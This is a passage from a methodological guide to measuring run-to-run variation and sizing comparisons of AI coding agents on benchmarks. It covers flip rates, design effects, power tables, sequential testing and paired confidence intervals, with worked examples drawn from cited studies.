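Repeatability helps in tracing a fault, but it can't replace independent reruns. If a seed made runs perfectly repeatable, five runs with that seed would produce the same result and give no more information about the agent's pass rate than one run. Giving two agents the same seed also doesn't equalise their luck, because their prompts differ and the same random number would select unrelated tokens.

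### Ten runs of twelve configurations

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One harness, nano-agent, was their own minimal design, and none of the models could have been trained in it. DeepSWE-preview had been trained in the other, R2E-Gym. The table shows each configuration's mean pass rate and, after the ±, the standard deviation of its ten run scores.

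| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

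The standard deviation is a better figure to quote than the gap between the best and worst runs (2.2 to 6.0 points, as noted earlier), because the gap grows with the number of runs. For ten runs, it is typically about three standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by more than two points about a third of the time, and by more than three points about one time in six. Many published improvements are no larger than these differences.

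Some score differences, however, are large enough that run variation doesn't put them in doubt. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, about 19 times the larger of the two standard deviations.

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The average spread was slightly higher, at 1.5 points compared with 1.2, though chance could explain the difference. The setting can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, so a score at that setting is a poor guide to the agent's performance at its recommended one.

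The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference between two trials typically came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it came at the ninth and 32nd tokens, respectively. Temperature 0 delays divergence by a few dozen tokens, which matters little in a long trial. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, but they did not test this.

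The total score understates how much runs differ, because tasks that change from pass to fail offset tasks that change from fail to pass. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share was 27%. *AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern in five runs of a GLM-5.1 agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, but its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

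### One task, attempted 52 times by each agent

A team that uses an agent for one important job cannot average out luck over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much results vary in that situation, using the flight-delay task described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. They combined three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and gave each of the six agents 52 attempts. The figures below exclude the ten attempts that broke the task's rules.

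The program the agents had to improve scored 0.7148, and every remaining attempt beat it. The agents' mean scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between attempts by the same agent was 0.0107. Almost all of this variation came from differences between the delivered programs. Retraining the same program changed its score by only about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights added an error of about 0.0005. Attempts that used more computing time tended to score higher, but the extra time may not have caused the improvement, since an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer.

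Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then compared the average of every possible set of three attempts by one agent with the average of every set of three by another agent with the same model. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair. The highest error rates matter least, because they occur when the agents are almost equal. The closest two agents with the same model differed by 0.0015.

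Some of the differences between the six agents are probably real. Their averages, each over about 50 attempts, were spread over 0.0095, but would typically be spread over only about 0.004 if the agents were equally good. The 0.0107 figure isn't directly comparable with 0.0095 because it describes single attempts, which vary far more than averages do. For the same reason, a few attempts per agent are not enough to find the real differences.

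Comparing single attempts can miss even an obvious improvement. In a later part of the experiment, the same three harnesses scored 0.0091 higher on average with the larger model GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.3 Flash. This difference is about seven standard errors from zero, but if each model were run once, the smaller one would score higher 28% of the time.

Costs also vary between identical attempts. In an initial study with three attempts per agent, the most expensive attempt typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. Hermes running one DeepSeek model cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 for the same job.

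These results come from a single task. If a benchmark averaged scores over 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation of that average would be about a tenth as large. The variation also includes the effects of any changes the providers made during the experiment, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could fix the names of the hosted models but not the servers behind them.

### Using a rerun as the control

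Liu and Han designed their study to test whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without network access, and reran each model in at least one harness. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 of the others.

On the 45 hard tasks, two runs of the same configuration had different outcomes on a median of 13% of the tasks. The figure was also 13% for two runs of the same model in different harnesses, and 26% for two runs of different models in the same harness. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, rerunning the same configuration changed the outcome on 6 to 8% of the tasks, and switching harnesses changed it on 7 to 8%.

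These figures do not prove that the harnesses are equally good. Suppose agents A and B solve a given task with probabilities p_A and p_B. Their results differ with probability p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A), while the average of their two rerun flip rates is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(p_A − p_B)².

If A is ten points better than B on every task, changing agents therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, which would be very hard to notice. Comparing flip rates works well for finding large differences on individual tasks. At face value, the 12 or 13 extra points from changing the model mean that two models' chances on the same task typically differ by about 35 points. Detecting smaller but consistent leads requires comparing pass rates.

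Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably won particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results from each other on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. That is about what chance would produce, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

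A statistically significant difference between harnesses in one run may not appear in another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode (p = 0.024 after correction for multiple tests). An evaluator with only the second run could have published this as a significant harness effect. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

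Some harness effects were clearly larger than the rerun differences. One was OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. In 34 trials, the model's reply was cut off at the maximum length and OpenCode did not ask it to continue. All but one of those trials failed. Claude Code had cut-off replies in 52 trials, but it asked the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's length limit on the affected tasks, its successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 trials. This is consistent with cut-off replies contributing to the deficit, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.076.

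OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of its two runs and mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, which gives a 90% interval of 7 to 23 points for the lead. This was the largest gap among many comparisons, so it probably overstates the true difference. On the larger task set, the two agents were less than two points apart.

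### Measuring run variation in a pilot

A pilot should run each configuration at least twice, on the whole task set or a random sample of it. It should use the settings planned for the main comparison and spread the runs over several days, because runs from a single afternoon would miss day-to-day changes at the provider. The evaluator should keep the result of every trial, not just the total scores.

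The quantity to estimate is the within-task variance, the mean of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a task. Putting the observed success rate directly into this formula gives too low an answer, because a few attempts often all succeed or all fail by luck. For a task with c successes in m attempts, the corrected estimate is

c(m − c) / (m(m − 1)).

With two runs, this is ½ for a task that flips and 0 for any other, so its average over the tasks is half the flip rate.

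Suppose an agent runs through 100 tasks three times. It solves 55 tasks every time, fails 25 every time and has mixed results on 20. Each mixed task has a sample variance of ⅓ and the others have zero, so the average within-task variance is 20 × ⅓ / 100, or 0.067. The standard deviation of a run's score should then be √(0.067/100), or 2.6 percentage points. On 500 similar tasks it would be 1.2 points.

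The evaluator can check this figure against the spread of the run scores. With n tasks, the within-task variance should be about n times the square of the run scores' standard deviation. For example, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks gives a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%. If the run scores vary much more than expected from the flip rate, something such as an outage or an overloaded machine probably affected many trials in the same run. The evaluator should find the cause before starting the main comparison.

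With only a few runs, this check is very rough. The table shows the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as multiples of the observed one, assuming run scores are normally distributed.

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

If three runs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.5 points, although it can't exceed 2.2 points for independent trials on 500 tasks. Counting the tasks that flip between two runs gives a much better estimate. If 75 of 500 tasks flip, the flip rate is 15%, with an interval of about 12 to 18%. This puts the standard deviation between 1.1 and 1.3 points, provided that nothing affected a whole run at once.

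*Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports an unusually small spread across five runs on SWE-bench Verified, with scores between 79.6% and 80.6% and a standard deviation of 0.37 points. If that were the true standard deviation, only about 1.4% of tasks would flip between two runs. Liu and Han's reruns with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flipped 6 to 8% at a similar pass rate. But the interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.2 to 1.1 points, which includes the 0.8 points that a 7% flip rate would give, so the five scores were probably close together partly by luck.

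A pilot that covers both agents also provides the two quantities in the earlier formula for the variance of a measured gap, W/(nm) + D/n. W, the combined within-task variance, is the average of the two agents' rerun flip rates. D, the variation of the true gap from task to task, is the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree, minus W, minus the square of the gap between their pass rates. Suppose the flip rates are 12% for A and 16% for B, the agents disagree on 20% of tasks, and their pass rates differ by four percentage points. W is then 0.14 and D is 0.20 − 0.14 − 0.04², or about 0.06.

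Dropping the tasks whose outcome changes between identical runs can bias a comparison of agents. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) did this as a check on its main results. It kept only the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which two runs of the baseline agent agreed (80 to 88% of them, depending on the model) and argued that this could not favour any method, but it can. Suppose that the baseline and a rival each have a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The baseline's two runs will agree on about 58 tasks, with nine solved twice and 49 failed twice. On those 58 tasks the baseline scores 16%, while the equally good rival is still expected to score 30%. The bias is smaller when most tasks are stable, but the evaluator can avoid it entirely by keeping all the tasks and averaging over the reruns.

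## Deciding how many tasks and how many runs

An evaluator can use the pilot's estimates of W (variation between runs) and D (variation in the true gap from task to task) to calculate in advance the smallest difference the main comparison can detect.

### The variance of a measured gap

Suppose agent A solves task i with probability aᵢ and agent B with probability bᵢ, so the true gap on that task is dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. Each agent attempts the task m times. A single attempt by A has variance aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), so A's average over m attempts has variance aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/m, and likewise for B. The two agents' errors are independent, so the variance of the measured gap is the sum of these two variances. Averaged over all tasks, it is W/m, where W is the sum of the two agents' mean within-task variances.

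If the tasks are a random sample, dᵢ also changes from one task to the next, with variance D. The measured gap on a randomly drawn task then has variance D + W/m, and the average over n independent tasks has variance

(D + W/m)/n.

This is the formula from the section on claims, rearranged. D again drops out if the claim is only about these tasks. A task that is equally easy for both agents doesn't add to D, since it raises aᵢ and bᵢ together.

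A gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of studies, the measured gap will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for the study to have 80% power. (For 90% power, the multiplier is 3.24.)

If D = 0.03, the true gap between two agents has a standard deviation of about 17 points across tasks. W is 0.225 if each agent's score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. For these values, the table shows the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a comparison would detect with 80% power.

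| Runs per agent | 500 tasks, claim about similar tasks | 500 tasks, claim about these tasks only | 89 tasks, claim about similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 0 | 5.1 |

If these variances apply to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, five runs of each agent can't reliably separate agents less than about eight points apart, and even unlimited runs couldn't reliably separate agents less than five points apart.

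### New tasks or more repeats

Suppose the budget allows T trials per agent, so that n × m = T. The variance is then D/n + W/T. The second part stays the same however the evaluator divides the trials, while the first part shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For a claim about a wider kind of work, new tasks are therefore always at least as good as repeats. With 500 trials per agent, the example gives:

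| Tasks | Runs per agent | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 6.3 points |
| 250 | 2 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 10 | 9.1 points |

By going from one run to two, the evaluator gives up only 0.4 points here and learns how much the agents vary between runs. Running 50 tasks ten times each is a poor use of the same money.

Counting every trial as a new task is a mistake. The variance formula can also be written as (D + W)/(nm) times 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ = D/(D + W). The multiplier 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, here the correlation between repeated measurements of the gap on the same task. In the example ρ is 0.12, so ten runs per task give a design effect of about 2.1, and 5,000 trials per agent give about the same precision as 2,400 single trials on separate tasks.

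*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit R code, shows how serious this mistake can be. It used a small pilot to calculate how many pairs of trials each model needed, but not how many tasks. It then used 36 tasks with 13 repeats each. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, the 468 pairs for a model gave only about as much information as 38 independent pairs, so the repeats added almost none. The paper acknowledges this and reports the smallest effects it could have detected.

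Treating trials as independent also makes confidence intervals too narrow. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* analysed 52,104 Terminal-Bench trials and found that this error would halve the intervals' width. Agents were fairly consistent across repeated attempts, and the main limit on the rankings was the small number of tasks.

Repeats are still useful in some cases. If the claim is only about the tasks in the test, repeats reduce all of the random error. If the evaluator has already used every sound task available, repeats are the only way left to improve precision. Reporting pass^k also requires several attempts at each task.

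Repeats can also be cheaper than new tasks. If preparing a task costs c and one trial by each agent costs t in total, the most precise design for a given budget has

m = √((W/D) × (c/t))

runs. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours auditing each new task, about what the audit of SWE-Bench Pro took, and a trial costs $10 per agent. Then c/t is 200/20 = 10, W/D is 7.5, and the best number of runs is √75, or about nine. If the tasks are free and plentiful, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run, or two to measure run variation.

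### How far the answer depends on D

D is harder to estimate than W, and it matters more as the number of runs grows. The table keeps W at 0.225 and the number of tasks at 500.

| D | Standard deviation of the true gap across tasks | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 points | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 17 points | 6.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 32 points | 7.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
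| 0.20 | 45 points | 8.2 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

A wrong guess about D has little effect on the detectable difference with one run, but with ten runs that difference could be anything from 2.3 to 5.9 points, depending on D. An evaluator who assumes a small D will therefore tend to choose too many runs and too few tasks.

D is usually small when the agents are closely related. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the noise from repeated answers typically exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to repeated answers. That makes D about W/36, so averaging over 36 runs would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter of its single-run value.

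Liu and Han's flip rates suggest the same pattern, with D near zero for two harnesses running the same model but possibly as high as about 0.12 for two models on the 45 hard tasks. Repeats are therefore more worthwhile when comparing two harnesses with the same model than when comparing two models.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for planning without a pilot. With one run per agent, the variance of the difference on a task, D + W, is often close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 50% this is 0.25, which gives a detectable difference of 6.3 points on 500 tasks. The rule overestimates the variance when the agents are similar. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which passed about 83% of the larger task set, the rule gives a variance of 0.14, but results from two harnesses differed on only 7 to 8% of tasks, so the variance was at most 0.08.

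### What published run counts leave out

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for 80% power at the usual significance threshold. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. The number of runs needed to detect a one-point difference ranges from 8 at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7 points) to 51 at the highest (1.8 points).

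These counts come from the formula for seeds in reinforcement learning, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ², where σ is now the standard deviation between runs. For a difference of two points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 1.5²/2² = 8.8. The formula has no term for the choice of tasks. On a benchmark of n tasks, 2σ² equals W/n (here 2 × 0.015² = 0.225/500), so the formula is the one derived above without D. The counts therefore apply only to claims about the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

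For a claim about similar tasks with D = 0.03, the smallest detectable difference on 500 tasks would be 2.9 points instead of two with nine runs, and 2.4 points instead of one with 36 runs. Detecting a one-point difference would take at least 2,350 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each.

The calculation also treats σ as known, which is a problem when it recommends very few runs. For example, it suggests that two runs per agent are enough to detect a five-point difference when σ is 1.5. But if the evaluator has to estimate σ from those four scores, a t-test will detect the difference only about 45% of the time. A standard deviation can't be estimated from one score, and an estimate from two is very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the true value running from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Estimating σ from the flips, as in the pilot, avoids most of this problem.

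A single run of each agent is enough to estimate D + W, and so to compute an interval for the wider claim. But it can't separate D from W, so the evaluator won't know whether to spend the rest of the budget on more tasks or more runs.

For a team with only one task, D is irrelevant. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that telling the agents apart in their flight-delay experiment would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the pair. A few runs still helped produce a better program. The best rule-abiding result of three attempts, chosen on the practice file, typically scored 0.0081 higher on the hidden flights than a single attempt, almost as much as the whole spread between the agents' averages.

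### Task sets that are too small

Liu and Han calculated power for one run per agent with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. Five disagreements that all favour the same agent give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.063, and six give 0.031. The result can therefore be significant at the 0.05 level only if the agents disagree on at least six tasks.

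Two harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks in their first round of runs, a rate that would give about six disagreements in 45 tasks. By chance, there would often be fewer than six, which is too few for a significant result even if they all favoured the same harness. In that one-sided case, 45 tasks would give a significant result only 62% of the time, and a difference of 13 points would be detected about half the time. At this rate of disagreement, no difference, however large, can be detected with 80% power on fewer than 55 tasks. With 447 tasks, the smallest detectable difference is 5.2 points. For the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs, it is 3.7 points on 445 scored tasks, because those runs disagreed less often.

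With a small task set, more runs would help only with claims about those tasks. If W is 0.14, five runs of each agent on the same 45 tasks would detect a difference of about seven points.

Small task sets are common because trials are expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested Claude on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, with three runs per task, to see whether files describing a project improve an agent's work. Pass rates with and without the files differed by no more than six points. The paper correctly averages the runs and treats the task as the unit of analysis, but with the variances in our example, 15 tasks and three runs would detect only differences of about 23 points or more. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the files.

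Showing that two agents are practically equal takes slightly more precision than detecting a difference of the same size. If the agents are equal and the margin is about 2.9 standard errors, the 90% interval for the gap will fall inside the margin in 80% of studies. In our example, 500 tasks could establish equality to within three points with ten runs, or to within 6.6 points with one run.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 144 tasks and three repeats. An early draft gave the smallest detectable difference as 4 to 5 points. The corrected figure is 8 to 10 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points. Testing for equality within the planned margin of five points would need about 1,500 effective pairs of observations, but the design has 400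 to 550.

### Planning with Miller's formulas

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard planning formulas for tests of language models. In this section's notation, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + w_A/m_A + w_B/m_B)/δ²,

where w_A and w_B are the two agents' within-task variances and m_A and m_B are their numbers of runs. When the number of tasks is fixed, solving for δ gives the smallest detectable difference.

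The formula allows a different number of runs for each agent, which can save money. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs for each agent is proportional to √(w/cost per trial). If A costs four times as much per trial as B and both have the same w, B should get twice as many runs.

Miller considers two models whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller calculates that, with no variation between runs, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Because of a small arithmetic error, the calculation uses D = 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models' chances of success. The correct value is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 727 questions. In a second example with 198 questions, Miller finds that increasing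 the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected D, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

The advice to use about 1,000 tasks is still reasonable for coding agents. With D = 0.03 and W = 0.225, detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,200 tasks with one run per task, 650 with five runs, or 460 with ten.

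All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project, such as the many Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, often aren't. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large on one reading test. In an appendix, Miller gives versions of D and W for grouped tasks and recommends sampling whole groups in a pilot.

### Srinivasan's framework and the number of harnesses

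Srinivasan (2026), in *Deployment Decision Reliability*, sizes agent evaluations with generalizability theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing tests. The method first divides the variance of the results into parts. One part comes from real differences between agents, one from differences in difficulty between tasks, one from agents doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and the rest from variation between attempts. A "decision study" then predicts how reliable other designs would be, using

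reliability = agent variance/(agent variance + error variance).

The error variance is the agent-by-task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the variance between runs of the same task divided by the total number of runs per agent. Differences in task difficulty cancel out when all agents attempt the same tasks.

According to Liu and Han, Srinivasan found that agents accounted for under 3% of the variance in outcomes, and agent-by-task effects for 7 to 23%. Suppose the shares are 3% for agents, 15% for agent-by-task effects and 40% for attempts. Running 50 tasks once each then gives a reliability of 3/(3 + 55/50), or 0.73. Running the same tasks five times each raises it to 0.87, but running 250 tasks once each raises it to 0.93 with the same number of trials.

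Srinivasan's shares also give a rough check on D. If each outcome is a pass or a failure and the average pass rate is near 50%, the total variance is about 0.25. The difference between two agents includes the agent-by-task effects of both, so D would be between 2 × 0.07 × 0.25 and 2 × 0.23 × 0.25, or about 0.035 to 0.115. The 0.03 in the main example would then be slightly optimistic.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to 22 benchmarks and adds the harness as a source of error. For a claim about models in general, the error variance includes the variance of the interaction between model and harness, divided by the number of harnesses, and adding tasks doesn't reduce this part. The reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but 0.15 to 0.84 for models, and unlimited similar tasks would raise the figures for models by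 at most 0.10. The size of the interaction is uncertain because most of the benchmarks the paper describes in detail had only two or three harnesses, but the conclusion about tasks follows from the formula.

Reliability depends on how widely the tested agents differ, so a leaderboard that includes both very weak and very strong agents can have a reliability of 0.95 even if the top five are indistinguishable. The smallest detectable difference is more useful for comparing two agents.

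### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding runs and retesting until the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false winner more likely, because each test gives two equally good agents another chance to look different. An evaluator might do this after finding a p-value of 0.08. The table shows how often the evaluator would report a false winner when testing at the 0.05 threshold after each of several equal batches of data.

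| Number of tests | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

With no limit on the number of tests, a false winner will almost certainly appear eventually. The figures apply when new tasks are added, or when new runs are added and the claim is only about the tasks tested. If the claim extends beyond those tasks and only new runs are added, the chance of a false winner rises more slowly, because the results share the same sample of tasks.

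The simplest design is to fix n and m in advance and test once. This can waste money when one agent is far ahead, so sequential designs allow early stopping with a stricter threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, which applies the same threshold at every look. With five planned looks, a result has to reach p < 0.016 instead of 0.05 to keep the overall chance of a false winner at 5%. To keep 80% power, the maximum number of tasks has to be about 23% larger than in a single-test design. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets a very strict threshold for early looks and one close to 0.05 at the end. Its maximum is only about 3% larger than in a single-test design, but it rarely stops early when the difference between agents is modest.

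Arviv and colleagues tested their approach on 1,000 pairs of models that answer questions about images. When the models differed by more than two points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This last comparison favours the sequential test because that test could continue through all 14,400 examples.

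The evaluator can also stop early when the interval lies inside the margin for practical equality, or when an important difference has become unlikely. Arviv and colleagues used these kinds of rules to test whether a new model was at least two points better than an old one, and needed 63% of the examples on average.

Pocock's method requires the evaluator to plan the number of looks in advance. Anytime-valid methods let the evaluator look after every result, and *CELEUS* (2026) notes that their intervals remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. In exchange, the intervals are wider at any given sample size. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make testing more efficient, adds that the savings from sequential testing depend on how hard the comparison is. They are smallest when the agents are close, which is when they are most needed.

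*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule for ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. It argues that Bayesian conclusions stay valid under any stopping rule. That is true of the probabilities the method assigns, given its assumptions, but it doesn't limit how often a comparison of two equally good agents would show a winner. Stopping at a target precision is still fairly safe, because the decision to stop depends on the width of the interval rather than on which agent is ahead.

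The paper also warns that the tasks must come in random order and that the model must not change during the test. If a benchmark lists its Django tasks together, an early look might cover little else. Easy trials also tend to finish first, so the evaluator should wait until both agents have finished a whole batch before looking at the results. Random order is useful even without planned looks. In Liu and Han's comparison, only 391 of 447 tasks were completed by all three harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5, but those tasks were still close to a random sample because the order was random and fixed beforehand.

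### From a pilot to a final design

Suppose an evaluator wants to make a claim about new bug reports, has 500 sound tasks, and considers four points the smallest difference that matters. Each trial costs $2, and the evaluator has $8,000 to spend after the pilot.

1. **Run the pilot.** The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random and runs each agent on them twice. The flip rates are 20% for A and 25% for B, the agents disagree on 25.6% of tasks, and their pass rates differ by three points. The calculation from the previous section then gives a W of 0.225 and a D of about 0.03.

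2. **Allow for error in D.** With only 100 tasks, the standard error of D is roughly 0.03, as large as the estimate itself. The evaluator therefore plans for both D = 0.03 and a pessimistic 0.09. The three-point gap from the pilot plays no part in choosing the target difference.

3. **See what the budget can detect.** The $8,000 pays for four runs of each agent on all 500 tasks. This design detects 3.7 points if D is 0.03 but only 4.8 points if D is 0.09.

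4. **Compare more runs with more tasks.** If D is 0.09, reaching four points with the same 500 tasks would take 19 runs per agent and cost $38,000. With four runs per agent, about 720 tasks would be enough, and the trials would cost about $11,500. The evaluator could spend up to $26,500 on finding and auditing another 220 tasks and still come out ahead.

5. **Change the claim if the money runs out.** If the evaluator can't afford more tasks, the options are to accept a detectable difference of 4.8 points or to limit the claim to the 500 tasks, for which four runs would detect about three points. If neither would help anyone choose between the agents, it is better not to run the comparison.

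6. **Check the design by simulation.** The formulas are approximate, especially with few tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* instead simulates passes and failures for different true gaps and numbers of tasks. The evaluator can do the same by giving each simulated task a chance of success for each agent, with an average gap of four points and the pilot's values of D and W. After generating a few thousand studies and analysing each one exactly as planned, the evaluator counts how many give a significant result. If the share is well below 80%, the design needs more tasks or runs.

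7. **Fix the numbers before the main runs.** The evaluator records n, m, the order of the tasks and any planned early looks. The pilot trials stay out of the main analysis unless the plan says otherwise, since an evaluator who has already seen which agent is ahead could include them only when they help.

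## Computing the difference and its interval

Suppose that agents A and B each make one run through the same 500 tasks, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| A fails | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 335 | 165 | 500 |

A solves 70% of the 500 tasks and B solves 67%, a gap of three percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 65 tasks that only one agent solves. A solves 40 of these and B solves 25, a difference of 15 tasks, or 3% of the total.

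### The paired interval

For a paired interval, each task gets a score of +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both agents get the same result. The average of the 500 scores is 0.03, which is the gap. Their variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

65/500 − 0.03² = 0.129.

The standard error is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points.

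An unpaired calculation uses only the two pass rates. The variances are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 for A and 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.221 for B, so the standard error is √(0.431/500), or 2.9 points. The interval is 3 ± 5.8 points, or −2.8 to 8.8. Without pairing, an evaluator would need about 1,670 tasks to match the precision of the paired calculation with 500.

Pairing helps because the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The variance of a difference is

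Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance measures how far the two results move together. Here it is 310/500 − 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.151, and subtracting twice that from 0.431 leaves 0.129. If the agents' results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 216 tasks instead of 65. An unusually hard draw of tasks lowers both scores and barely changes the gap, but the unpaired formula treats each agent's draw as separate luck.

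Pairing helps most when the agents are closely related. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with compressed versions of themselves. If both versions answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them, the unpaired standard error is 2.2 times as large as the paired one.

Separate intervals for each agent can also mislead, because readers often take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. A's interval runs from 66% to 74% and B's from 63% to 71%. If A had won 43 of the 65 disagreements, the gap of 4.2 points would be significant (p = 0.01), but the separate intervals would still overlap.

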